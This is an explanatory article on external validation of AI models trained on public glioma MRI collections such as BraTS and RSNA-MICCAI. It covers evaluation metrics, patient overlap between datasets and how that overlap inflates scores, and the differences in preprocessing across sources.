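# External validation of AI models trained on public glioma MRI collections (BraTS and RSNA-MICCAI)

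## The public glioma collections and what external validation means

Gliomas, tumours that arise from the brain's supporting cells, are the most common malignant tumours to begin in the adult brain. Pathologists grade them by aggressiveness, up to grade 4. Glioblastoma, a grade 4 tumour, is the most common aggressive form in adults. Average survival is about 14 months with surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy, and four months without treatment, according to Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues (2021) in *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification*.

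Much of the AI research on gliomas relies on BraTS, the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge, a competition held every year since 2012. The name also refers to the datasets its organisers release. Developers usually train a model on some BraTS patients and score it on others from the same release, which is internal validation. External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on different patients from a source that played no part in building it. This gives a better estimate of how the model would perform in a hospital that supplied none of the training scans.

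### What the models receive and what they predict

BraTS supplies four kinds of MRI scan for each patient. T1 shows the anatomy. T1c is a T1 scan taken after an injection of contrast agent, which brightens places where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, as it does in active tumour. T2 is sensitive to water and so shows swelling. FLAIR resembles T2 but suppresses the signal from the fluid that surrounds the brain and fills its cavities, so swelling next to that fluid stands out.

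A model may perform one of three tasks on these scans. Segmentation marks which voxels (3D pixels) belong to the tumour. MGMT prediction estimates whether the promoter of the MGMT gene, the stretch of DNA that switches the gene on, carries methyl groups. The gene codes for a DNA repair enzyme, and methylation of its promoter predicts benefit from the drug temozolomide. IDH prediction estimates whether the tumour has an IDH mutation, which distinguishes the main adult glioma types. Laboratories normally test for both markers in tissue from surgery, so a reliable prediction from a scan would give the result earlier and without an operation.

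BraTS scores segmentation on three regions, each nested in the next:

- The enhancing tumour is the part that looks brighter on T1c than on T1, and brighter than healthy white matter on T1c.
- The tumour core is the enhancing tumour plus the dead tissue inside it. It is roughly what a surgeon would aim to remove.
- The whole tumour is the core plus the surrounding swollen or invaded tissue, which is bright on FLAIR.

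Baid and colleagues point out that these are regions of an image, not strict biological entities. Some living tumour does not enhance and can blend into the surrounding swelling on a scan.

### How to read the scores

The Dice score measures overlap. If P is the set of voxels that the model marks and R the set in the reference outline, then

Dice = 2 × |P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|).

A model that marks 1,200 voxels where the reference has 1,000, with 900 in common, has a Dice score of (2 × 900) / (1,200 + 1,000), or 0.82. The same error of a few voxels lowers the score far more for a small region than for a large one, which is one reason scores for enhancing tumour tend to be lower than those for whole tumour.

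Dice doesn't show where the errors lie, so BraTS has long paired it with the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95). Evaluators measure the distance from every point on the surface of the model's outline to the nearest point on the reference surface, then repeat this from the reference to the model. The plain Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances, so a single stray voxel can determine it. HD95 instead takes the 95th percentile in each direction and is usually reported as the larger of the two. It is measured in millimetres, and lower is better. When a model misses a region entirely, there is no distance to measure, so evaluators substitute a fixed penalty. *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 337 mm. A few complete misses can therefore dominate an average HD95.

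The 2025 challenge scored each lesion separately, matching connected pieces of tumour in the model's outline to those in the reference outline. A model that misses a small second lesion scores only slightly lower on ordinary Dice but much lower on lesion-wise Dice. The two scores are not comparable, even when papers call both "Dice".

For MGMT and IDH status the usual measure is the AUC. Take every possible pair of one patient who has the marker and one who does not. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the patient who has it:

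AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / all pairs.

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC depends only on order, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged. Baid and colleagues ranked MGMT entries by AUC but warned that it has no straightforward clinical meaning and does not guarantee calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 70 of every 100 patients given a probability of 70% have the marker.

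### BraTS from 2012 to 2026

The first BraTS challenge had 50 cases, 35 for training and 15 for testing. The total reached 238 in 2014, 391 in 2016, 660 in 2020 and 2,040 in 2021. The 2021 collection has 1,251 cases for training, 219 for validation and 570 for a test set that the organisers keep hidden.

Between 2014 and 2016, the BraTS organisers added many scans from TCGA-GBM, a collection of glioblastomas, and TCGA-LGG, a collection of lower-grade gliomas. Some of those scans were taken after surgery. In 2017, neuroradiologists sorted the scans in both collections, which covered 262 patients in TCGA-GBM and 199 in TCGA-LGG. From then until 2021, BraTS used only scans taken before any operation. A model trained on the 2015 data has therefore learned from different stages of the disease than one trained on the 2020 data.

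The 2021 edition had two tasks, segmentation (Task 1) and MGMT prediction (Task 2). Researchers call the Task 2 scans and labels the RSNA-MICCAI dataset, after two of the societies behind the challenge. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2021) described both tasks as using a single dataset of 2,040 patients from 37 institutions, so Task 2 is not an external test for a model trained on Task 1 scans. The tasks can look like separate collections because segmentation ran on a platform called Synapse, MGMT prediction ran on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and the files came in different formats. The Cancer Imaging Archive, a public repository of cancer scans, now offers the data for both tasks together for 1,480 of the 2,040 patients.

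From 2023, BraTS also included meningiomas, brain metastases, children's tumours and patients in sub-Saharan Africa. The 2024 adult glioma task switched to scans taken after treatment. For 2025, the organisers merged the 2023 and 2024 glioma data. They planned for 4,000 cases (2,800 for training, 400 for validation and 800 for testing), according to their design document, *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Cluster of Challenges*.

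Qu and colleagues, who came second in that task, counted 1,251 pre-treatment cases from 1,133 patients and 1,621 post-treatment cases from 731 patients in the labelled data the organisers released. Because 34 patients were in both groups, the 2,872 cases came from 1,830 people. A case in BraTS is one patient at one time, so anyone who splits the data by case risks putting the same person on both sides of the split. The 2025 labels also include the resection cavity, the hole that surgery leaves, which counts as neither tumour core nor whole tumour. The cavity is label 4, which meant enhancing tumour in 2021.

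Task 1 of BraTS 2026, the latest edition, concerns brain metastases and reuses the 2025 data, according to *Brain Metastases Segmentation for BraTS 2026 Task 1* (2026). Another task is to build one model that works across tumour types. In *Generalizable Brain Tumor Segmentation with Self-Training and Tumor-Aware Deformations*, Zan Grande, Alves and colleagues (2026) describe its data as 1,351 labelled volumes, 1,138 unlabelled ones and 451 for validation. The labelled volumes come from adult gliomas, meningiomas and metastases, and the validation set also includes African patients and children's tumours.

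*The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (2026) reuses BraTS 2025 data but labels each training case with a code for its institution, so a developer can leave whole hospitals out of training and test on them. This small addition may be the more useful novelty of 2026 for external validation.

### Other public cohorts

The table lists the main collections of glioma scans that hospitals and research programmes have released under their own names. The figures for UCSF-PDGM and the TCGA collections come from *The University of California San Francisco Preoperative Diffuse Glioma MRI Dataset* (Calabrese, Villanueva-Meyer and Rudie, 2022). Those for UPENN-GBM, Erasmus, UTSW-Glioma and UCSD-PTGBM come from *A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status* (Hollet, Robinson and colleagues, 2026). Hollet and colleagues counted only the patients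 they used, which can be fewer than a hospital released. For example, they used 494 of the 501 patients in UCSF-PDGM. A dash means neither paper gives the figure.

| Collection | Patients | Years | Grades | IDH-mutant | Do the scans precede treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF-PDGM | 501 | 2015–2021 | 2–4 | 21% | Yes, though 69 patients had already had a biopsy |
| UPENN-GBM | 515 | 2006–2018 | 4 | 3.1% | Yes |
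| TCGA-GBM | 262 | – | 4 | – | Some do, some do not |
| TCGA-LGG | 199 | – | 2–3 | – | Some do, some do not |
| Erasmus Glioma Database | 467 | 2008–2019 | 2–4 | 33% | Yes |
| UTSW-Glioma | 619 | – | 2–4 | 28% | Yes |
| UCSD-PTGBM | 123 | – | 4 | 9.8% | No |
| LUMIERE | – | – | 4 | – | Mixed: repeated scans of the same patients over time |
| MU-Glioma-Post | – | – | – | – | No |

A cohort's size is a poor guide to whether it suits a given test. UPENN-GBM has 515 patients in this count, but only 16 have an IDH mutation, so any estimate of how well a model detects the mutation there depends on those patients. Tumour grade can also distort results. In UCSF-PDGM, about four in five grade 2 tumours carry the mutation, compared with 7% of grade 4 tumours, so a model could score well on a mixed cohort largely by telling low grades from high ones.

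Treatment also matters when choosing a test collection. If a model trained on pre-treatment BraTS scans is tested on the Erasmus or UTSW patients, the hospital changes but the stage of disease stays the same. With UCSD-PTGBM both change, since 85% of its patients had already had tumour removed. If the score falls there, the test alone cannot show whether new scanners or surgical cavities caused the drop. BraTS also includes parts of several of these collections, so a test set may contain patients the model was trained on.

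### The ladder of evidence

Tests of a model differ in how much they change between training and testing. From weakest to strongest, the usual ones are:

1. Cross-validation. The developer divides one dataset into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until every part has served as the test. The hospitals, scanners and annotators stay the same throughout.
2. A held-out split. The developer sets some patients aside and scores the finished model on them. This protects against tuning the model to its test patients, provided that all scans of a patient stay on one side, as Qu and colleagues ensured for their 34 patients with scans in both groups.
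3. Another BraTS edition. How much this adds depends on the pair. The organisers built the 2021 data by enlarging the 2020 data, so a test of one on the other may involve many of the same people. *On the Role of MRI Sequences in Cross-Dataset Generalization* (2026) pairs BraTS 2020 with BraTS 2024, which is a much bigger change: from pre-operative scans at a few institutions to post-treatment scans at many.
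4. Another public dataset. Here the hospital, the scanners and often the annotators are new. The scans are still a tidy selection, however. For UCSF-PDGM, Calabrese and colleagues dropped 11 cases with severe image artefacts and 33 with missing scans, and a hospital that uses a model has to deal with patients like those.
5. Clinical data from several hospitals. The test patients are those whom the hospitals actually treat, with the scans they actually had, and several sites show whether performance holds from one to the next.

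The hidden test set of a BraTS challenge falls between internal and external validation. It is stricter than a split competitors draw themselves because they never see it, but many of its patients come from the same institutions as the training data. For 2021, the organisers also planned to score entries on a cohort from outside the training and validation data, which comes close to an external test.

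Internal validation scores can be far too high, though they are not always. One of the models that Zan Grande and colleagues trained for BraTS 2026 averaged a Dice score of 0.898 in five-fold cross-validation but 0.814 on the official validation set, which included unfamiliar tumours and populations. Their final model showed no such drop, scoring 0.812 on its own held-out patients and 0.824 on the official set. The comparison is loose because the held-out group had only 68 cases and the two internal scores come from different procedures. Still, the results show that we can't correct internal scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

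### How many studies test externally

Two systematic reviews from 2026 counted how often researchers go beyond internal validation. Both cover brain tumours in general, including many studies that classify single image slices by tumour type, so neither gives a rate for glioma models alone.

*Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* (Almudaimeegh, Alwashmi and Hamd, 2026) covers 117 experimental studies published between January 2017 and May 2026. Fifteen (13%) reported a test on an independent external dataset or across datasets. Of the 39 that reported Dice scores on BraTS, six gave results on two or more independent datasets. In studies that did test on other datasets, performance fell by roughly 2.5 to 15 percentage points. One reviewer did all the screening and extraction, and the background material contains slips (it gives BraTS 30 cases in 2012, where the organisers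 list 50), so the exact count is less reliable than its approximate size.

*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) covered 213 studies published between January 2018 and March 2026. Two people independently screened studies and extracted data. Of the 213 studies, 40 (18.8%) performed external validation, 166 used only internal validation and seven did not report how they validated.

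The higher figure is partly due to a broad definition. Brak and colleagues counted tests across public benchmarks as external, giving the example of training on BraTS 2020 and testing on BraTS 2021. Most of the 40 studies used this kind of cross-dataset test. The reviewers describe validation on clinical data from several institutions as rare but give no number. Their list of exemplary external validations includes a study that used only BraTS 2018 to 2021 data. It also includes an MGMT study that used the RSNA-MICCAI data and, as its external set, scans from TCGA-GBM, one of the collections included in RSNA-MICCAI. Elsewhere in the review, they list the MGMT study as having no external validation.

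This looseness may help explain why externally validated models scored no worse than internally validated ones in the same review. The 20 externally validated studies that reported Dice averaged 0.905, and the 41 internally validated ones averaged 0.887, a difference well within chance. These averages don't show whether performance drops on external data, because the two groups contain different models tested on different data, and some of the "external" test sets barely differed from the training collection. Measuring the drop requires scoring one fixed model on internal and external test sets known to contain different patients.

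## Checking that the test patients are new

Researchers using public glioma data can easily test a model on its own training patients by accident. BraTS 2021 includes scans from several collections that researchers now use as external test sets, and the same person has a different ID in each.

### Where the BraTS 2021 patients came from

Baid and colleagues report that the organisers combined pre-operative scans from five public collections (TCGA-GBM, TCGA-LGG, CPTAC-GBM, IvyGAP and ACRIN-FMISO-Brain) with scans from individual hospitals. Two of the contributors, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California San Francisco, also released patient scans in their own collections, UPENN-GBM and UCSF-PDGM.

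The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA) lists all seven collections as sources. It counts 299 UCSF-PDGM cases in the BraTS data it distributes, and it warns that BraTS data "often have some overlap with other TCIA Collections, cases, and series". It gives no counts for the other six, but researchers have worked some out. Abbad Andaloussi, Maser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring adult glioma through MRI*, reviewed 28 public datasets and traced patients from TCGA-GBM, TCGA-LGG and IvyGAP. The count for UPENN-GBM comes from Öchsner, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *A single model for glioblastoma segmentation with and without T2-FLAIR*. The collection sizes in the table below come from Calabrese and colleagues, except the UPENN-GBM size, which is the count used by Astaraki, Lazzeroni and Toma-Dasu (2026) in *A comprehensive evaluation of MRI-based radiogenomics and prognosis prediction in glioma*.

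| Source | Patients in the source | Cases in BraTS 2021 | Which BraTS sets the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPENN-GBM | 611 | 403 | Training |
| UCSF-PDGM | 501 | 299 | Training and validation |
| TCGA-GBM | 262 | 102 | Training |
| TCGA-LGG | 199 | 65 | Training |
| IvyGAP | 39 | 30 | Training |
| CPTAC-GBM | 66 | – | – |
| ACRIN-FMISO-Brain | 45 | – | – |

The first two rows matter most because UPENN-GBM and UCSF-PDGM are popular external test sets, being large and including MGMT and IDH results. UPENN-GBM supplied about a third of the 1,251 training cases. If a developer trains on BraTS 2021 and tests on all of UCSF-PDGM, about 60% of the test patients are also in the BraTS data. Even specialists can miss this overlap. Abbad Andaloussi and colleagues counted 264 BraTS 2021 patients from other public datasets, but their count omits both UPENN-GBM and UCSF-PDGM.

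The data sources differ slightly by task. The archive does not list TCGA-LGG or ACRIN-FMISO-Brain as sources for MGMT prediction, so patients from those collections should be new to a model trained only on the RSNA-MICCAI dataset. The archive does not divide the UCSF-PDGM cases by task, but the hospital's metadata does.

Calabrese and colleagues also report that 387 of their 501 cases went through quality review for BraTS 2021, which is 88 more than the archive released. Some of the 88 may be in the hidden test set. This would not compromise an external test, because developers don't receive the hidden test data and so cannot train on it.

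### Overlap between BraTS editions

A test on another BraTS edition can include many of the patients the model was trained on. Abbad Andaloussi and colleagues counted 365 of the 369 BraTS 2020 training cases in the 2021 training set, where they make up 29% of the cases. Brak and colleagues counted a test of a 2020 model on the 2021 data as external, but it is external only if the developer first removes the shared cases. The adult glioma data in BraTS 2023 are the 2021 data under a new name, so neither set provides new patients for testing a model trained on the other.

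The risk of repeated patients is much lower in the post-treatment data first used in 2024. Qu and colleagues found 34 patients in both the pre-treatment and post-treatment data, which is only about 5% of the post-treatment group.

A dataset with a different name can still contain patients from the training data. *The Brain Tumor Sequence Registration (BraTS-Reg) Challenge* (2021) pairs a pre-operative scan with a follow-up scan for each of 250 patients. These patients come from TCGA-GBM, TCGA-LGG, IvyGAP, CPTAC-GBM and hospitals affiliated with the organisers, so some may well be in BraTS 2021 too. The public collection IvyGAP-Radiomics contains the pre-operative scans of 37 of the 39 IvyGAP patients, with added outlines and measurements.

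### How much overlap can inflate a score

For a model that predicts MGMT or IDH status, a short calculation gives an upper limit. Suppose a share f of the test patients in each class were in the training data and the model memorised them all. It then ranks every memorised positive patient above every negative one, and every memorised negative patient below every positive one. Let A be the model's true AUC, the one it would get on new patients alone.

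Now pick one positive and one negative patient at random. If the model memorised either of them, the pair is in the right order. The chance that it memorised neither is (1 − f)², and it gets such a pair wrong with probability 1 − A. So

measured AUC = 1 − (1 − f)²(1 − A).

Suppose a nearly useless model has a true AUC of 0.55. If 30% of the test patients were also in the training data, the measured AUC is 1 − 0.49 × 0.45, or 0.78, which would look promising. At 10% overlap it is 0.64, and at 60%, roughly the share for UCSF-PDGM, it is 0.93. The effect grows quickly because the model correctly ranks every pair that includes a memorised patient. If the overlap differs between the classes, (1 − f)² becomes (1 − f₁)(1 − f₀), with one share for each class.

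This is a worst case. Real models don't remember every training patient perfectly, and a patient whose scan was in the training data without an MGMT label gives an MGMT model no answer to memorise. The formula is still useful for judging a published result, because it can be turned around:

true AUC ≥ 1 − (1 − measured AUC) / (1 − f)².

If a model has a reported AUC of 0.70 but 20% of the test patients were also in its training set, its AUC on new patients could be as low as 0.53.

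Segmentation scores are less sensitive to patient overlap. A mean Dice score is an average over patients, so the inflation is proportional to the share of test patients the model has already seen. Suppose a model trained on BraTS 2020 scores 0.85 on new patients and 0.95 on those it has seen. It would average 0.88 on the full 2021 training set, where 29% of patients are ones it has seen. This error of 0.03 is small compared with the one in the AUC example, but large enough to hide much of a real drop in performance between hospitals.

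### Running the check

The check needs a list of the model's training patients and a list of the proposed test patients. It goes as follows.

1. Write down every dataset that had a part in building the model. This includes the BraTS validation set. Its labels are secret, but developers see their scores on it and choose between models accordingly, as Qu and colleagues did for their 2025 entry. It also includes any data used for pretraining.
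2. Download the archive's ID table, BraTS2021_MappingToTCIA.xlsx, which links BraTS IDs to the IDs in the source collections. Look up each training patient and note the source ID. The archive also provides a list of files that have no counterpart in its older collections, NotPreviouslyInTCIA.csv.
3. For UCSF-PDGM, use the BraTS21 ID column in the collection's metadata. Two further columns show whether each patient was in the training or validation set for segmentation and for MGMT prediction.
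4. Remove every matched patient from the test set, with all of that person's scans.
5. Where IDs are missing, compare the images themselves and have someone look at the closest pairs.

Inconsistent formatting can spoil the third step. A copy of UCSF-PDGM on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, comes with a note that the metadata uses three-digit patient numbers while the image folders use four-digit ones. For example, the patient listed as UCSF-PDGM-004 has a folder called UCSF-PDGM-0004 and is BraTS2021_00097 in BraTS. A program that compares the two UCSF-PDGM names as text finds no match, which can be mistaken for a lack of overlap. Removing the prefix and comparing the numbers avoids this error. According to the same note, about 298 of the 495 patients overlap, close to the archive's figure, and the metadata has 501 rows because six are follow-up or duplicate studies.

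Comparing patient IDs across collections cannot reveal shared patients without a translation table, because each collection numbers its patients in its own way. *Integrative Cross-Modal Fusion of Preoperative MRI and Histopathological Signatures* reports that a cross-check of subject identifiers across TCGA-GBM, CPTAC-GBM, UPENN-GBM, UCSF-PDGM and LUMIERE found no overlap. The risk of overlap was fairly low because BraTS was not among the datasets, but a search for identical IDs could not have found a person who was in two of them.

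There are two reasons to remove every scan of a training patient, not just the scans used in training. First, another scan of the same patient shows the same brain, usually with much the same tumour and the same MGMT status. Second, the records identify patients more reliably than individual scans. According to the archive, nobody kept track of exactly which original scan became which BraTS file, so its lists are a best effort at reconstructing the link.

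### Searching for matching images

The quickest image search uses file fingerprints. An algorithm such as SHA-256 turns a file's contents into a short code, and two files with the same code are almost certainly identical. This catches few repeated scans in BraTS, because one scan can exist in several processed versions with different fingerprints. For segmentation, the organisers removed the skull from each scan, aligned the scan to a standard brain template and resampled it to 1 mm voxels. For MGMT prediction, they returned the skull-stripped scans to their original position and resolution. Calabrese and colleagues instead aligned each patient's scans to that patient's own FLAIR image.

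Finding these requires a search that tolerates such changes. *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories* (2026) describes one for T1 brain scans, called HAPPEN. It first compares SHA-256 fingerprints to find exact duplicates. A neural network, trained to give similar codes to scans of one person and different codes to scans of different people, then proposes further matches, which human reviewers judge. In the repository where its developers tested it, HAPPEN found 1,316 groups of exactly duplicated scans. The reviewers supported another 1,275 groups that fingerprints alone would have missed, in which different scans seemed to belong to one person under several IDs.

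HAPPEN was not built for glioma patients, whose brains can change considerably between scans as a tumour grows or after an operation. Anyone who uses an image search for these patients should measure how many matches it misses. UCSF-PDGM is convenient for this because the metadata already identifies about 300 of its patients in BraTS. If a search finds only 250 of those known matches, it will probably miss a similar share of the unknown ones, or a larger share if they are harder to find.

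### What the check cannot catch

The largest gap is patients whose scans hospitals gave to BraTS privately, because they have no ID in a public collection and the table cannot link them to anything. Baid and colleagues name data contributors at hospitals in Munich, Toronto, St Louis, Bern and Mumbai, among other places. If one of these hospitals tests a BraTS model on its own records, it may be using patients whose scans it contributed, and only its own staff or the BraTS organisers can find out. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025) pooled BraTS with UPENN-GBM and UCSF-PDGM, and its team asked the principal investigators of each dataset which cases the datasets shared. This is slow, but it covers records that are not in any public table.

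Different case IDs can also belong to the same patient, because some BraTS patients have more than one case. Deleting one ID may therefore leave the same patient in the data under another. *GLI-AL* (2026), which adds labels for healthy tissue and other lesions to the BraTS 2023 training cases, does not claim that a case ID stands for one verified person.

Finding no duplicate images doesn't prove that the test patients are new either. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) shows, through comparisons on a popular collection of tumour images, that checking for duplicate images and checking for shared patients cannot replace each other. That collection has 233 patient IDs, but treating IDs that differ only in their endings as the same patient would reduce the count to 209. Without the original scanner files, nobody can tell which number is right.

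Finally, patients who are new to a model may still come from a hospital that supplied its training data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of three public collections of brain tumour scans, checks for duplicated images, shared patients and confounding by source. If one hospital's patients have the marker more often than another's, a model can score well by recognising the hospital. As a quick test, the audit recommends training a simple model on the file headers alone, without the images. If that model predicts the diagnosis, the data contain clues to it other than the tumour.

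### Removing patients from the test set or from training

Anyone testing a finished model can only remove overlap by dropping the patients it was trained on from the test set. That leaves about 200 patients in UCSF-PDGM and at most 208 in UPENN-GBM, all from hospitals that supplied many of the training scans.

A developer who can retrain the model can do better by holding out a whole collection for testing. Öchsner and colleagues removed all 403 UPENN-GBM cases from BraTS 2021, trained on the other 848 and tested on the 403, so both the patients and the hospital were new to the model. They still don't call this validation on unrelated clinical data, because the UPENN-GBM scans went through the same standard processing as the rest of BraTS. *Federated radiomics analysis of preoperative MRI across institutions* similarly excluded TCGA-GBM, TCGA-LGG and UPENN-GBM patients from BraTS 2021 before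 using those collections separately.

The simplest way to ensure that test patients are new is to use a cohort that never contributed to BraTS. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* takes models trained on BraTS 2020 and tests them on 39 patients from RHUH-GBM, a Spanish hospital's collection, and 95 glioma patients from BraTS-Africa. Neither overlaps with BraTS 2020. However, the BraTS-Africa challenge set also has 95 cases, and it is unclear from the papers describing the data whether they are the same 95.

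Test patients are of little use for external validation if the model was pretrained on their scans. *Text-Guided Refinement of Multi-sequence Glioma Subregion Segmentation with a Vision-Language Foundation Model* (2026) adapts a foundation model, a large model pretrained on many datasets, to BraTS gliomas. Its cross-dataset test used 100 other cases, 25 of them from UPENN-GBM. Because the pretraining included these public datasets, the paper presents the result as a test of transfer, not external validation. As foundation models become more common, fewer public cohorts will be new to the models that researchers want to test.

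### Case study: 1,788 patients in four datasets

Astaraki and colleagues show why readers have to check each test separately. They predicted MGMT status, IDH status and survival for 1,788 patients from what they call "four independent datasets": RSNA-MICCAI (585 patients), UPENN-GBM (611), UCSF-PDGM (501) and LUMIERE (91).

The four collections are not independent, because the archive lists UPENN-GBM and UCSF-PDGM as sources of the RSNA-MICCAI data. The total of 1,788 is the sum of the four sizes, and the paper reports no removal of duplicates. The number of different people is probably well below 1,788, though it should be at least 1,203, the total without RSNA-MICCAI. The 1,398 patients in the MGMT analysis include repeats for the same reason.

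However, this overlap does not affect the tests across datasets. Astaraki and colleagues knew that RSNA-MICCAI contains UCSF-PDGM patients and did not test between the two. They trained their MGMT and IDH models on UCSF-PDGM and tested them on UPENN-GBM and LUMIERE. For survival, they trained on UPENN-GBM and tested on UCSF-PDGM and LUMIERE. None of these pairs includes RSNA-MICCAI or has any known overlap.

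A different leak does affect those tests. Astaraki and colleagues chose their models' settings using a random 20% of all four datasets combined. Patients from the later test sets therefore had a small influence on the models, so the tests are not strictly external. Choosing a few settings leaks far less information than training on those patients would. Any such leak would also tend to raise the scores, so it cannot explain why the MGMT model reached an AUC of only 0.63 on UPENN-GBM.

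## Putting scans from different sources into the same format

A BraTS model was trained only on scans that went through one processing pipeline. Scans straight from a hospital come in another file format, vary in orientation, voxel size and brightness, and include the skull. Unless a tester processes them as the BraTS organisers did, a low score may be due to differences in processing rather than in the patients.

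### The BraTS 2021 pipeline

CBICA, the University of Pennsylvania imaging centre behind the pipeline, distributes it in a free toolkit called CaPTk. A run takes about 30 minutes on an eight-core computer. The steps are:

1. Conversion from DICOM to NIfTI. Scanners save DICOM files, whose headers record the patient, the scanner and the scan settings. A NIfTI file holds the image and little else besides its voxel size and orientation. Conversion protects privacy but discards nearly everything about how the scan was made.
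2. Reorientation. The software makes the axes of every scan run in the same anatomical directions.
3. Registration. The software aligns T1, T2 and FLAIR to T1c, then T1c to SRI24, a standard template of the normal adult brain. The alignment is rigid: it shifts and rotates the head without stretching it, so the tumour keeps its true size. The original head position is lost.
4. Resampling to 1 mm cubes, on a grid of 240 × 240 × 155 voxels. The software estimates each new voxel from its neighbours. A scan with 5 mm slices ends up with about five times as many slices but no more detail, and the new file doesn't show how thick the originals were.
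5. Skull-stripping. A neural network marks the brain, and the software sets everything else to zero. This prevents anyone from reconstructing the patient's face. If the network wrongly cuts away tumour at the edge of the brain, the segmentation model never sees it.

Later editions changed some of these steps. According to *The 2024 Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* (2024), the organisers first stripped the skull with HD-BET, then registered the scans to a different template, MNI, using affine registration, which can also stretch the head. A stretch of 5% in each direction would increase a tumour's volume by 16%. Several hospitals used similar pipelines of their own.

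A tester has to align scans to the brain template used in the BraTS edition the model was trained on. BraTS Orchestrator's *Preprocessing*, a guide to software for running leading challenge models, lists SRI24 as the template for adult glioma models from before 2024 and MNI152 for later ones.

### Why the two tasks of 2021 have different formats

The organisers processed the MGMT scans in Task 2 with the same pipeline as the Task 1 scans, then partly reversed it. According to Baid and colleagues, the organisers aligned each skull-stripped scan to its original DICOM scan, moved it back into that position and converted it to DICOM. They did this separately for each sequence, so a patient's four scans may not share a grid. They then removed all non-essential information from the headers. The Cancer Imaging Archive warns that the image size varies and that the files don't strictly follow the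 DICOM standard.

A model trained on Task 1 files can't use Task 2 files as they are, even for the same patient. In *Multi-View MRI Approach for Classification of MGMT Methylation in Glioblastoma Patients* (2025), Alyahya, Alruwayqi and colleagues used CaPTk to return the Task 2 scans to the SRI24 template. Two of the 585 cases failed this step and were excluded. The other scans had now been moved to the template, back to the patient's position and to the template again, and each resampling blurs an image slightly.

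### What nobody can reconstruct

The archive's link between original scans and BraTS files is only a best effort, so nobody can prove that a local copy of the pipeline reproduces the released files exactly. The transformation matrices, which record how the software moved each scan, are also unavailable, so carrying a BraTS outline back to the original scan requires estimating the alignment again.

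Because the headers are missing, a tester also can't group BraTS results by scanner make, field strength or scan settings, or check whether a model has learned to recognise scanners. Methods that correct for scanner differences often need to know which scanner made each scan. For patients from public collections, the original files still hold some of this information. Kondrateva, Druzhinina and colleagues (2022), in *Negligible effect of brain MRI data preprocessing for tumor segmentation*, checked the original files for 102 TCGA-GBM patients and found three scanner manufacturers and at least 28 scanning protocols. The BraTS versions of such scans all have the same grid and voxel size.

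### Reproducing the pipeline in a hospital

Hospitals often have to depart from the official steps. For example, *Deep learning-based algorithm for postoperative glioblastoma MRI segmentation* used CaPTk to align patients' scans to SRI24 but a different tool, SynthStrip, to strip the skull. *BrainLesion Suite* (2025) describes a newer toolkit that lets users swap the registration and skull-stripping methods. Naming the toolkit is therefore not enough for someone else to repeat the processing, so a report should name each method and its version.

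*A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025) calls for identical skull-stripping tools, thresholds and quality checks across datasets. That is a sensible default, although it doesn't measure what a mismatch costs. A hospital can measure this for itself before the main test:

- Choose some BraTS 2021 validation patients whose original scans are in the public archive, preferably those with only one plausible original for each sequence.
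- Process the originals locally and run the model on both the local and the released versions.
- Compare the two outlines with each other. This needs no reference labels, and because the patient is the same, any large disagreement points to the processing.

CaPTk can save the transformation matrices from a local run. The hospital should keep them so it can map the model's outline back onto the original scan, where radiologists will want to see it.

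File headers can also be wrong. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) reports five scans in a public collection of brain metastases whose headers give two different voxel sizes, 0.9375 mm and 1 mm. The same tumour measures 60 mm or 56 mm across, depending on which value a program reads. Ten of that study's 17 public datasets still included the skull, so testers can't assume public scans are ready to use.

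### Bias-field correction and intensity normalisation

BraTS leaves two further steps to the user. The first is bias-field correction, usually done with the N4 algorithm, which removes the gradual shading that an uneven magnetic field adds to a scan. CaPTk applies the correction temporarily to help align the scans, then discards the corrected images, so the final scans still have the shading. Some other pipelines keep the correction. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) does so because shading that varies by scanner could mislead a model trained on data from several centres.

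The second step is intensity normalisation. MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so the same tissue may read 100 on one scanner and 600 on another. The most common remedy is the z-score. *DeepGlioSeg*, for example, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the brain voxels and replaces each brain voxel's value X with

X′ = (X − μ) / σ.

The result depends on which voxels are used to calculate μ and σ. Suppose that on a FLAIR scan, healthy tissue has a mean intensity of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, while tumour and swelling have a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 30. The table shows the resulting values for a healthy voxel of 100 and a tumour voxel of 180.

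| Voxels used for μ and σ | μ | σ | Healthy voxel becomes | Tumour voxel becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, with tumour filling 2% of it | 101.6 | 23.1 | −0.07 | 3.39 |
| Brain, with tumour filling 15% of it | 112.0 | 35.9 | −0.33 | 1.89 |
| Brain with 2% tumour, plus a loose mask that is 10% black background | 91.4 | 37.6 | 0.23 | 2.36 |
| Brain with 2% tumour, plus all the background in the file | 16.3 | 38.4 | 2.18 | 4.27 |

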